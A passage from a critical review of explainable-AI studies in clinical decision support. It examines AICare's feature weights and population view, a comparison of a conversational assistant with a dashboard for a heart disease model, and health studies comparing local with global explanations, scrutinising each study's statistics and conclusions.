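ConCare also learns how quickly old results lose their influence. In data from kidney patients, creatinine and potassium results lost influence faster than albumin and body weight results did.

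The usual formula for the weight of feature n is

wₙ = e^(scoreₙ) / Σ e^(scoreₘ)

where the sum runs over all the features. Suppose a model has only albumin, diastolic blood pressure and potassium, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The weights are 45%, 27% and 27%. By the next visit the patient's albumin has dropped and its score has risen to 2.5, so the weights become 79%, 11% and 11%. Blood pressure has lost more than half of its weight although its score is the same as before. A clinician comparing the two visits could wrongly conclude that blood pressure had become less of a concern.

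Like the rule-based scores for arm lymphoedema, the weights don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. *Mortality prediction with adaptive feature importance recalibration for peritoneal dialysis patients* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of AICare, gives examples of both. One woman's albumin fell from 38 to 20.8 g/L and received 53.9% of the weight. At her last visit before she died, it received 66.2%, and her predicted risk was 90.3%. Albumin also often received at least half of the weight in patients whose level was above 40 g/L, but for them it pointed towards survival. A clinician who sees "Albumin 60%" therefore has to work out from the albumin level and the predicted risk whether it is the main reason for alarm or for reassurance.

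Each weight can also reflect more than one feature. Because of the second step, the list for albumin already contains information from other features, so a weight of 66% does not mean that albumin alone accounts for two-thirds of the prediction.

### The four modules

| Module | What it shows | Local or global |
|---|---|---|
| Risk trajectory | The predicted risk at each visit, with the most heavily weighted measurements drawn over it | Local |
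| Risk factors | Every feature at the latest visit, with its value and weight, sorted by weight | Local |
| Written recommendation | A language model's summary of the case, with advice | Local |
| Population analysis | A feature's values, weights and predicted risks across a sample of patients | Global |

The first three modules share the patient's main screen, and the population analysis has its own screen. Larger dots on the trajectory mean larger weights. Clicking a feature in the list adds its past values to the trajectory, so a clinician can see, for example, whether albumin fell as the risk rose.

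The language model that writes the recommendation receives the latest predicted risk, the weights and the latest test results. The prompt does not include earlier visits, although the text is supposed to summarise how the risk has changed. The prompt also includes an instruction not to mention specific values. This may be why a chief physician called the advice "boilerplate" and an obstetrician wanted explicit risks at 28 or 34 weeks instead. Another obstetrician liked the text as a "quick consult note".

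### Reading the population view

Zhu and colleagues build the population view by running the model on 100 randomly sampled cases and pooling the results from all the cases' visits. Each point records a feature's value, its weight and the predicted risk, which the clinician can plot in two or three dimensions.

If each case is one patient, the view contains between about 650 and 1,900 points, depending on the hospital. Patients with long records contribute more points than those with short ones. A sample of 100 can also miss rare problems. A condition that affects 2% of patients would be missing from about one sample in eight.

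One such chart in the 2023 version plots albumin on the horizontal axis and its weight on the vertical axis, with each visit coloured red for a high predicted risk or green for a low one. The points form a V with its lowest point at 32 g/L, so albumin gets more weight the further it is from that value. The points on the left are mostly red and those on the right mostly green. The chart for systolic blood pressure is L-shaped, with large weights at low pressures and almost no weight above 130 mmHg.

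A clinician whose patient has an albumin of 25 g/L and an albumin weight of 45% could check on this chart whether the model usually gives albumin that much weight at that level. As in the pneumonia model, the local and global numbers come from the same calculation. Unlike a ranking by average importance, the chart also uses colour to show which values go with high risk. A fault like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model might show up as a cluster of green points where a physician would expect red.

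However, the colours show the patient's whole predicted risk, not just the part due to the feature on the chart. If frail, elderly patients tend to have low creatinine, the points for low creatinine will be red partly because of the patients' age.

This matters if people use the charts to set treatment targets, as Ma and colleagues did. They recommend keeping creatinine at 900 μmol/L or more for most patients on peritoneal dialysis, because the model gave it little weight above that level and usually predicted a low risk. The usual reference range for outpatients is 62 to 115 μmol/L. Ma and colleagues explain that low creatinine can be a sign of low muscle mass and poor nutrition. If so, raising creatinine without improving nutrition would be pointless. They also warn against using their observations in clinical practice without further validation.

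These targets also have a technical problem. In their preprint of the same study, Ma and colleagues write that they used the formula above for predictions but a different one to extract medical findings. The second formula makes the most important features stand out more but predicts slightly less well. The charts may therefore describe a somewhat different model from the one whose accuracy the study reports.

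### What the 16 clinicians did

Eight of the participants worked with kidney patients at a regional hospital in Xuzhou. Five kidney specialists or trainees and three obstetricians came from Peking University Third Hospital, a leading national hospital. The participants included two nurses and ranged from medical students to chief physicians with more than 20 years' experience. On average, they rated their familiarity with AI decision support at 2.8 out of 5, although two rated themselves as experts.

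After ten minutes of training, each participant assessed ten real, anonymised cases from their own specialty. They used AICare for five and a static summary of the patient's record for the other five, with the same patient data but no predictions or interactive charts. Nine participants started with AICare and seven with the summary. The researchers deliberately included some cases the model had got wrong.

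For each case, participants placed the patient's risk in one of four bands and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. After each set of five cases, participants rated their workload on six scales, such as mental demand and frustration. At the end, they rated AICare's usability, their trust in it and the usefulness of each module, and nine gave interviews.

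| Measure | Participants | Plain records | AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Accuracy, senior clinicians | 5 | 56.0% | 80.0% | 0.253 |
| Accuracy, junior clinicians | 3 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 0.580 |

Participants found the work less demanding with AICare and felt more confident in their answers. But the study compared the whole system with plain records. No participant used AICare without its population view or saw its predictions without the explanations, so the study can't show which part made the difference. The lower workload may have come from seeing test results as trend lines instead of tables, which doesn't require a model. A resident at the national hospital called the risk trends very intuitive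 and contrasted them with the effort of reading tables.

### More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

The accuracy figures cover only the eight participants in Xuzhou. Together they got 25 of 40 cases right with plain records and 29 of 40 with AICare. Eight people are too few to support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that AICare maintained accuracy. If the reported p-value is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy with AICare runs from a loss of about 35 percentage points to a gain of about 55.

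It is also unclear how hard the cases were. One table in the paper lists five deaths among the ten Xuzhou patients, but the model's reported scores for them are possible only if three died. If three died, someone who called every patient low-risk would have scored 70%, nearly as high as participants scored with AICare.

Confidence rose among these eight people too, from 3.63 to 3.90 (p = 0.052). Whether that is good depends on which answers they became more confident about. A physician might, for example, ask a colleague for advice whenever her confidence is 3 or lower. If AICare raises her confidence to 4 only when she is right, she saves time and still gets help with her mistakes, but if it does so on every case, she stops getting that help. Average confidence would rise either way, and Zhu and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

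They also do not report how often participants followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the cases included wrong predictions, these figures could have provided a rough measure of appropriate reliance. The measure would have been only rough because participants did not record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate, while the explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy. AICare's explanations could have had the same effect, but its clinicians saw the prediction and the explanations together, so their effects can't be separated.

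Participants' trust in AICare averaged a fairly high 5.18 out of 7. Like the trust ratings in the diabetes study, this average does not show whether they trusted the right predictions.

### How senior and junior clinicians differed

In screen recordings, nine senior clinicians interacted with AICare more often than three junior clinicians did. On average, the seniors hovered over points on the risk curve 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for the juniors. They also paged through the list of risk factors more often (2.04 against 0.93) and moved more often between past trends and current values (1.69 against 0.40). All three differences were statistically significant.

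The seniors took longer per case with AICare than with plain records (132 seconds versus 114), and the juniors took less time (75 versus 111), but neither difference was significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors checked the model's reasoning against their own, while juniors used AICare's output to structure their analysis. They worry that juniors could come to accept predictions without checking them.

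The accuracy results seem to fit this worry, since the juniors checked less and got 9 of 15 cases right with AICare, compared with 11 of 15 without it. But the two extra mistakes could easily be chance, and following the model too readily does not explain all of the juniors' errors. Their average and standard deviation imply that one junior got two of five AICare cases right, another got three, and the third got four. The model was right on eight of the ten cases, so it was right on at least three of any five. The junior with two right answers must therefore have been wrong at least once when the model was right.

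The "junior" label is also doubtful. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but only one of the eight Xuzhou participants fits that definition, so at least two of the three juniors in the accuracy results must have had more than five years. The same three people are the juniors in the screen recordings.

Hovering does not necessarily mean checking, either. Several participants found the risk chart messy or overwhelming when it showed many measurements at once, so some of the seniors' extra activity may have come from trying to read it. The seniors were 80% accurate with AICare, the same as the model alone on the ten cases. They may have reached that score by checking carefully, by following the model, or by doing some of each.

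Three people in Xuzhou are too few to settle how experience affects people's use of AI, and other research is mixed. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), novices tend to rely on AI too much because they are worse at detecting errors, while experts may rely on it too little. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

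### Mixed opinions of the population view

Participants rated the usefulness of each module from 1 to 5, and Zhu and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Module | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk trajectory | 82.8 | 12.0 | 75 |
| Risk factors | 81.3 | 19.4 | 50 |
| Written recommendation | 78.1 | 20.2 | 25 |
| Population analysis | 76.6 | 25.0 | 25 |

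AICare's population analysis ranked last, whereas health professionals had rated the diabetes dashboard's population charts at least as useful as anything else on the screen. But a few different ratings would have changed AICare's ranking. One step on the original scale is 25 points, so the population analysis would have tied with the written recommendation if one participant had rated it one step higher. Four such changes would have tied it with the risk trajectory.

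Everyone gave the trajectory at least 4 out of 5, while ratings of the population analysis ran from 2 to 5. In Xuzhou, a resident and an attending physician liked the population analysis because it put a patient's values in context and helped them set local safety thresholds, with green and red zones. The obstetricians in Beijing were less convinced. One said it had "research value", and another said it had a "high learning curve" and that engineers would be more likely to use it, to validate the model.

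The obstetricians gave AICare as a whole lower ratings than the Xuzhou clinicians did (66.7 against 85.2 for usefulness), so the disagreement may reflect the specialty or the hospital as much as the population view. The obstetricians' model was also less accurate.

These are opinions about the module, and there is no evidence of how it affected anyone's decisions. The researchers counted three behaviours, none of which involved the population view, so the recordings don't show how often participants opened it while assessing a patient. The clinicians who wanted to use it to set thresholds would also face the same problem as with the creatinine target.

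### When a weight looks wrong

Several clinicians lost trust in AICare when its explanations contradicted what they knew. One chief physician distrusted it after it gave high priority to cystatin C, a blood marker, in a case where she thought this contradicted conventional knowledge. An associate chief nurse suspected that the model overemphasised uric acid across patients. Another chief physician lost trust when a written recommendation mentioned digestive disease, which was not in the patient's record. She said that doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

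The missing sign on the weights could explain the digestive disease error. If having no digestive disease lowered the patient's risk, the feature could have had a value of zero and still received a large weight. It would then have been in the list of key factors given to the language model, which might have treated it as a problem. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether this happened, but listing the factors that raise the risk separately from those that lower it would make the mistake less likely.

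A population view can address the nurse's doubt about uric acid with a chart of its weight across hundreds of visits.

An unexpected weight did not always reduce trust. An attending physician who usually looked at albumin and potassium saw that the model emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to look into the literature. Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians learn from disagreeing with the model only if its reasons are plausible.

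Plausibility is a useful check, but it will miss errors that look reasonable. Clinicians said they trusted AICare more when they could click on a visit and see the measurements behind the prediction. The measurements confirm that albumin fell, but not that the model drew the right conclusion from it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

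### Showing the population view on demand

Zhu and colleagues recommend that future systems first show only the overall risk trend and the three most important factors. The full list of features and the population analysis would appear when the clinician asks for them or when the system detects something unusual. This would address complaints about clutter, which probably contributed to AICare's modest usability score of 63.9 out of 100. The researchers have not tested the idea, and AICare's population view is already on a separate screen.

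If people must ask for an explanation, mostly those who already have doubts will see it. In this study, the juniors looked at the fewest details, so they would probably open the population view least. Even the explanations on the main screen can replace checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge.

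AICare could help by warning clinicians automatically, for example by opening the uric acid chart when uric acid has a much higher weight for one patient than for others with similar levels. This would catch predictions that are unusual for the model, but not systematic faults like the asthma pattern. To find those, someone with clinical knowledge would have to review the population charts before the hospital starts using the model, when there is time to learn how to read them.

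## Dashboard or conversation for a heart disease model

Zhu and colleagues suggested showing AICare's population analysis only on demand. Users could, for example, request it by typing a question. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared typing questions with using a dashboard. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both to examine the same model, which predicts whether a patient has heart disease.

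The model is a decision tree that reaches each prediction in at most four steps. The researchers trained it on 237 patients from the Cleveland Clinic and tested it on 60 others. It classified 48 of them correctly. Their figures imply that it missed 7 of the 28 patients with heart disease and wrongly flagged 5 of the 32 without it.

Both interfaces offered counterfactuals and SHAP values for one patient and for the whole model. Both also let users change a patient's values and see the new prediction. The dashboard was Explainer Dashboard, a widely used open-source program that puts local and global charts in neighbouring panels. The conversational interface used a language model to select which explanation to fetch.

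### From a question to a function call

Suppose a physician asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most. The system sends the language model her question, part of the conversation so far and descriptions of 20 available functions. The language model returns two function calls, `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`, with a sentence about what it will do. The system's own server runs the functions and puts the results into prewritten templates, without ever sending them back to the language model.

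This design keeps patient records away from the outside company that runs the language model and prevents the language model from misquoting a result. But the company still receives whatever the physician types. When she asks what would happen if a 58-year-old man's cholesterol fell from 280 to 200, those details leave the hospital.

The design also prevents the language model from interpreting the results, because the model writes its sentence before the server computes them. It therefore can't name the single most important factor when asked, and one participant noticed that it tended to return a ranked table instead.

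The language model also can't detect from the results that it has called the wrong function. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 messages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they used in the user study, handled 87% of them correctly, but only 2 of the 15 that conflicted with the earlier conversation. When a message didn't specify a patient, two of the other models sometimes filled in patient 0 or 1 without notifying the user. A physician could then read an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's risk. The screen lists the function calls, so she could catch the mistake if she checked them.

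### What the five participants could find

Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people and excluded five, whose answers showed signs of AI use or other misconduct. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student, and students of physiotherapy and public health. None specialized in machine learning, though some had a working knowledge of it. They worked online without supervision and answered six questions with each interface. The table leaves out the question of whether the most important feature was meaningful to them, because it had no right answer.

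| Question | Assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model (assistant) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 correct | 2 full answers, 1 fragment, 2 "can't find" |
| What is this patient's prediction? | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| What happens if one feature changes? | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| Which feature contributed most for this patient? | 4 gave the top local feature | 5 gave the top global feature |
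| What else would change the prediction? | 5 full answers | 4 full answers, 1 gave up on a chart |

The first row compares answers to two different questions, so it is weak evidence about the interfaces. The one participant who answered wrongly with the assistant named the model behind the predictions as "gemini 3.1 flash lite", which is the language model that handled the conversation. Someone who makes this mistake might judge a prediction by how well the chatbot writes. Barbu and colleagues suggest making it visible on the screen that the two models are separate, as it is on a dashboard.

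### Did they confuse the patient with the population?

The largest difference was on the question about one patient's most important feature. With the assistant, four participants correctly named resting blood pressure for patient 39. On the dashboard, all five were asked about patient 55 and named "thal", the top feature in the global ranking. Barbu and colleagues take "thal" to mean thalassaemia, a blood disorder. They conclude that the dashboard left people unsure which view to use, while the assistant answered only about the patient in question.

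This explanation is plausible, because `feature_importance_patient` can only return a local result. But two participants' answers suggest a different confusion. One wrote, "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me". Another answered "thal = 3.0" and added that the average of the population "should probably be excluded as the starting point".

A value of 3.0 belongs to one patient and would not appear in a global ranking. The "average of population" sounds like the baseline SHAP starts from. So these two participants were probably looking at patient 55's own SHAP chart and wondering whether the baseline counted as a feature. If so, thal may have been the right answer, since the top global feature is often also the top local one. Readers can't check this because Barbu and colleagues do not give patient 55's attributions.

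The comparison would be weak even if all five were wrong. People always saw patient 39 with the assistant and patient 55 with the dashboard, so the difference may be due to the patients. And if four people succeed only with the assistant and nobody succeeds only with the dashboard, the p-value is 0.125.

### Why the interviewees wanted both

Participants rated the assistant higher for ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale for each. For trust and likelihood of future use, the median difference was zero. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces the same ratings.

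Three of the five participants were interviewed, and all three wanted an integrated tool. One proposed putting a chat panel in the dashboard, and another proposed putting the dashboard's charts in the chat. Participants valued the assistant because it was easier to start using and its answers were clearly about one patient. They valued the dashboard because it showed local and global information at once and included visual reference values. A radiotherapy student said that a dashboard also looks more professional because it demonstrates the user's expertise.

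These are useful design ideas, but interviewees gave nothing up by asking for both, and nobody had tried a combined version. The tasks also didn't test the dashboard's main advantage, because no question required participants to compare a patient with the population, such as whether the model usually gives blood pressure as much weight as it did for patient 39. A clinician using the assistant would have to know the comparison was possible before asking for it. The assistant suggests follow-up questions, which could prompt people to look at the global view, but the researchers don't report whether they did.

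### Larger comparisons of asking and clicking

Barbu and colleagues write that researchers have usually evaluated conversational systems without comparing them with a dashboard. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison, using the same open-source dashboard, in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning. Each worker answered five questions about a diabetes model with the dashboard and five similar ones by typing questions to TalkToModel. Like Barbu's assistant, TalkToModel turns a question into commands and fills in templates with the results.

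Participants could choose "could not determine" instead of answering a question. With TalkToModel, they answered 86% of the questions, and 92% of those answers were correct. With the dashboard, they answered 75%, and 66% of those answers were correct. They therefore got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard.

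Healthcare workers made 47% of their mistakes on the dashboard when answering two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction. To answer them, they had to open the right tab, select the local explanation for the right patient and rank the features. This is better evidence that local explanations can be hard to find on a dashboard than the evidence from Barbu's five participants. But most of the work was looking up facts, which TalkToModel did for the participants. Finding a local explanation is only the first step in judging whether its reasons are good.

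In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested how people used explanations when making loan decisions with an AI's advice. They divided 306 people into five groups. One group saw only the advice. The others could also use a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces to get the same five explanations, which included local SHAP values and global charts of each feature's effect. Everyone made a decision before seeing the advice and could change that decision afterward.

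| Interface | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chat with fixed options | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chat with a language model | 11% | 48% | 63% |

The table leaves out a second fixed-option chat, which gave similar results. People in every group with explanations followed wrong advice more often than those who saw only the advice. Those who used the language model did so significantly more often than those who used the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suspect that fluent explanations make people think they understand the AI better than they do.

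These participants were not clinicians, and their language model described the explanations in its own words, which Barbu's design prevents. However, users of the chat with fixed options, which had no language model, also resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanations. Removing generated text alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

### Adding a conversation to a dashboard

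Two studies of clinicians tested tools that combine a dashboard with a chatbot, as Barbu's interviewees wanted. In *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT*, Chan, You and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned teams of physicians and medical students to use a bleeding-risk dashboard with or without a chatbot. In preliminary results from 55 people, perceived ease of use rose most with the chatbot, while intention to use such systems rose most with the dashboard alone. Trust rose in both groups. The researchers did no statistical tests because the sample was small and they were still recruiting.

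The other tool is the diabetes system by Samimi and colleagues, which places a patient's record, the explanations and a chatbot side by side. Its first version explained the model's behaviour across the whole dataset. Two nurses who helped with the design strongly preferred explanations for individual patients, so the researchers made the feature contributions local. The tool still shows the population in two ways, through grey distribution charts behind each of the patient's values and through a new *feature range analysis*.

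The range analysis starts with everyone who gets the same prediction from the model, such as "likely to have diabetes". For each important feature, it finds the 25th and 75th percentiles of the group's values. The system labels the interval between them the "AI-observed range" and shows it next to a range from the medical literature. A clinician can then see whether the people the model flags have values that are also worrying by medical standards.

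This interval only shows which values are common among people with the same prediction, although Samimi and colleagues describe it as the source of the feature's influence on predictions. In the three-feature diabetes model from earlier, with independent, normally distributed features, the middle half of people with a predicted risk above 50% have a glucose value between about +0.9 and +1.8. The example patient's glucose of +2 is outside that range, even though it is the main reason for the patient's 73% risk. A clinician could wrongly conclude from this that the glucose value mattered less.

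Agreement between the two ranges is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Samimi and colleagues chose their interval over a wider one, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, partly because it matched the medical ranges well. Seventeen of the 30 health professionals in their study said the overlap increased their confidence in the system.

### Scientific evidence and trust

A help button beside each feature opens a summary of the scientific evidence, with references. The researchers used a language model to collect this evidence from journals, clinical guidelines and large population studies, then checked every reference by hand and stored the results. The chatbot turns requests for a supported explanation into a command, much as TalkToModel does, and passes other questions to a general language model. This model, unlike the one in Barbu's design, receives the patient's values and the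 data on the screen.

Of the 30 participants, 23 were nurses and 21 had specialised training in diabetes care. All but one said the chatbot helped them understand the system's explanations, and eight said it clarified the difference between the AI-observed and scientific ranges. The average rating for understandability was 3.77 in the first task and 4.05 in the last, which focused on the chatbot. The increase is about a third of a standard deviation.

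With 30 people, this study gives broader evidence of what health professionals like than Barbu's, which had five. But everyone used the same combined system, so the study can't show whether the chatbot was better than the dashboard alone. The tasks also differed and came in a fixed order, so ratings may have risen as people got used to the system. The researchers excluded anyone who asked the chatbot far fewer questions than the others, which could have removed people who found it unhelpful. In one task, participants had to identify the most important features, but the paper reports no scores for correct answers, so the finding is about self-reported understanding.

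The average trust rating rose from 3.37 in the first task to 3.88 in the last, and 28 participants said the scientific evidence increased their trust. But eight said they couldn't fully trust AI because it could not replace a clinician, and eight were unsure where its data came from. One participant wanted to read the cited papers before deciding whether to trust them.

Samimi and colleagues conclude that the evidence helped participants *calibrate* their trust, or bring it closer to what the system deserved. But they did not test whether participants trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones, which they would have needed to show to support this conclusion. The model was wrong for about one in four patients in its test data. A reference showing that high glucose is a risk factor for diabetes is just as true for those patients, and the system mainly presented evidence that supported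 its explanations. The evidence could therefore have raised trust in wrong predictions as much as in right ones.

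## Health studies that compare local with global explanations

Samimi and colleagues tested only a combined system. Other researchers have compared local explanations with global ones in health settings, and their results seem to conflict. Students were more satisfied with local explanations, most people in an online study seemed to prefer global ones, and ten physicians rated a global chart well above a local one. Some of this conflict disappears on a closer look at the numbers, and much of the rest arises because the researchers use "global" to mean very different things.

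### A tutorial at the start or a reason every week

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) asked 80 psychology students to play a patient with stomach trouble who consults a simulated diagnostic system, MediBot. The visits covered six imaginary weeks and took about 20 minutes. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms. The patient improved for a while and then got worse, and after week 4 MediBot changed its diagnosis to the correct one, coeliac disease.

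One group of students got no explanations. Each week, the local group saw a chart of how likely each disease was and a written justification for that week's decision. Before the first visit, the global group got a tutorial on how MediBot starts with the most likely disease and will therefore sometimes be wrong. The tutorial described one case where the first diagnosis was right and one where it was wrong. "Global" here means a lesson about a diagnostic strategy, without any ranking of symptoms or data about other patients.

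After each week, the students rated MediBot's explanations on six scales from 1 to 21, including satisfaction, trust and accuracy. The local group gave the highest ratings, and the difference was largest around the change of diagnosis. The tutorial group's ratings did not differ from those of the group without explanations, although the tutorial had warned students about this kind of error.

The evidence that explanations had an effect is stronger for satisfaction than for trust. Their effect on satisfaction varied significantly from week to week (p = 0.01), which fits the idea that they mattered most when the diagnosis changed. Their effect on trust did not vary significantly (p = 0.50), and the overall difference in trust between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05). The researchers also compared each pair of groups on every scale in every week, a total of 108 comparisons. At the 5% level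 they used, five or six of these would be significant by chance even if the explanations had no effect.

The timing also favoured the local group. Its members had just read an explanation when they rated MediBot's explanations, while the tutorial group had received none since the start.

At the end, the students rated their agreement with four statements about MediBot on a five-point scale. The table shows how much more favorable each group's ratings were than those of the group without explanations. For the two negative statements, a more favorable rating means less agreement.

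| Statement | Local group | Tutorial group | p for local against tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| I do not understand what MediBot is doing | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| MediBot is following a systematic elimination method | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| MediBot is behaving erratically | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| I understand why MediBot changed its mind | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The tutorial improved students' sense of understanding compared with no explanation, but there is no evidence that it did so more than the weekly explanations. Both the tutorial group and the local group did significantly better than the students without explanations on the second and fourth statements. None of the four differences between the two groups is close to significant, and the local group did slightly better on three of the statements. Alam and Mueller write that the tutorial group did significantly better than the local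 group on the first two statements, but their own table contradicts this.

Explanations of single decisions conveyed the general method as well as a lesson about it did, perhaps because the local group saw one explanation after another. In these, one disease became less likely and another more likely, so the group could watch the elimination happen. A nurse who reads local explanations for many patients might likewise get a sense of how a model usually behaves.

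All four statements measure self-reported understanding. Asking students to predict what MediBot would do with a different patient would have been a better test of the tutorial.

### Every rule or only the patient's own

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) use "global" to mean something much closer to the model itself in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*. They used data from 2,669 people to build decision trees that predict coronary heart disease within ten years. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of questions, and each path through it can be written as a rule.

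The study's local explanation is the rule that applies to the patient. For example, a man might be at high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than a certain amount, even though he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is normal. The global explanation lists every rule in the tree that leads to high risk and identifies the one the patient satisfies. It includes the local explanation, so the study compares a local explanation alone with local and global explanations together.

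The researchers recruited 50 people online and excluded one for careless answers. About 82% of the rest were between 18 and 30, far younger than the patients in the scenarios. Everyone saw an easy and a hard version of each kind of explanation, and the hard versions came from larger trees. For each patient, participants ticked the features they thought the model had used, both before and after reading the explanation. They also rated the explanation, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

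| Measure | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps me completely understand" the prediction | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| I understand how the model would treat another patient | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Longer than necessary | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Features classified wrongly, of 11 | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |

People found the global explanations wordier but did not rate them significantly higher or lower for completeness (p = 0.42) or understanding (p = 0.44).

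The claim that most participants preferred global explanations comes from a later step, in which the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the 49 participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. Eleven strongly preferred local explanations, 22 rated global explanations slightly higher, and 16 preferred global explanations but criticised how they were written. The last two groups together make up the majority, 38 of 49.

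This is weak evidence of a majority preference. A clustering algorithm groups people who happened to give similar answers, so it will find groups with different tastes even in random ratings. Testing whether a group prefers global explanations is partly circular, since that preference helped to define the group. Even so, only the 11 people who favoured local explanations showed a clear difference in their ratings under the researchers' strictest threshold (p ≤ 0.001). The study suggests that people's tastes vary, but showing that those tastes are stable would require a second round of ratings from the same people.

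### Were the global explanations harder to understand?

Participants made more than twice as many mistakes about which features mattered after a global explanation than after a local one, and the difference was significant. Their ratings did not show this difference, so this is another study in which self-reported understanding did not match tested understanding.

But the test was harder for global explanations. The right answers after a local explanation were the features in the patient's own rule, whereas after a global explanation they were all the features in the tree. Someone who read the whole list, found the rule for this patient and ticked only its features would have understood the prediction but lost marks.

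Readers can adjust for part of this with the published error counts, which imply that participants had to find about four features in the easy local case and five in the hard one, but seven in each global case.

| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features to find | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of these that people missed | 16% | 27% | 25% | 41% |

On this measure, people did about as well with the easy global explanation as with the hard local one. The hard global explanation still did worst. Length probably contributed, and so did the phrase "even if", which introduced features that seemed to point the other way. About half or more of the participants left such features out. The scoring also counts sex as a feature people should have ticked, although sex could not have changed any tree's predictions because each tree covered only one sex.

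The test also didn't ask participants to predict what the model would do with another patient, which is the task a global explanation should help with most. They only rated how well they understood what it would do. In John-Mathews's experiment on loans, people who saw a full points table did better on that kind of question than people who saw attributions. Someone with all the heart disease rules could in principle work out the prediction for any patient, but a single rule is enough only for patients who satisfy it.

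### Rankings for health professionals

*Explaining Machine Learning Predictions of Decision Support Systems in Healthcare* (2022) compared a global ranking of features with a local one, using real patients' health records and feedback from physicians and nurses. Their feedback matters because students and online panels cannot show what clinicians need. The researchers measured how much the professionals trusted and relied on each explanation.

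The researchers concluded that global importance was enough when a patient's record was small, but that local importance made more sense when it was large. They plan to build a hybrid that combines the two methods automatically.

This pattern is plausible. If a new patient's record contains only an age and two blood tests, a local explanation has only three items to rank, and a general account of what the model relies on may be just as useful. A patient with ten years of records may have hundreds of entries, and a global ranking can't show which of them matter now. That global importance is "enough" for small records is also a weaker claim than that it is better.

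Hiding the local explanation for patients with short records would be risky. The model has less data on these patients, so clinicians may have more reason to check what its prediction depends on. Higher trust in the global ranking would be a drawback if the ranking made a prediction based on three values seem as reliable as any other.

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes a pilot study with ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians. The study is a small part of the paper, which is about checking heart disease models for bias before and after deployment. In half-hour sessions, each physician reviewed three patient cases with several explanations and rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5.

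| Explanation | Scope | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP ranking for the whole dataset | Global | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactuals | Local | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| LIME | Local | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| SHAP waterfall plot for one patient | Local | Not reported | Not reported |

The explanations rated 4.5 and 3.1 differ in method (SHAP and LIME) as well as scope, so the gap is not clear evidence in favor of global explanations. One physician called LIME too technical for routine use without extra support, which is a complaint about how it presents its results. The waterfall plot would be a much fairer comparison, since it also uses SHAP and shows how each feature moves one patient's prediction away from the baseline. Hossain and colleagues showed it to all ten physicians and write that they collected ratings for each type of explanation, but they don't publish a rating for this plot.

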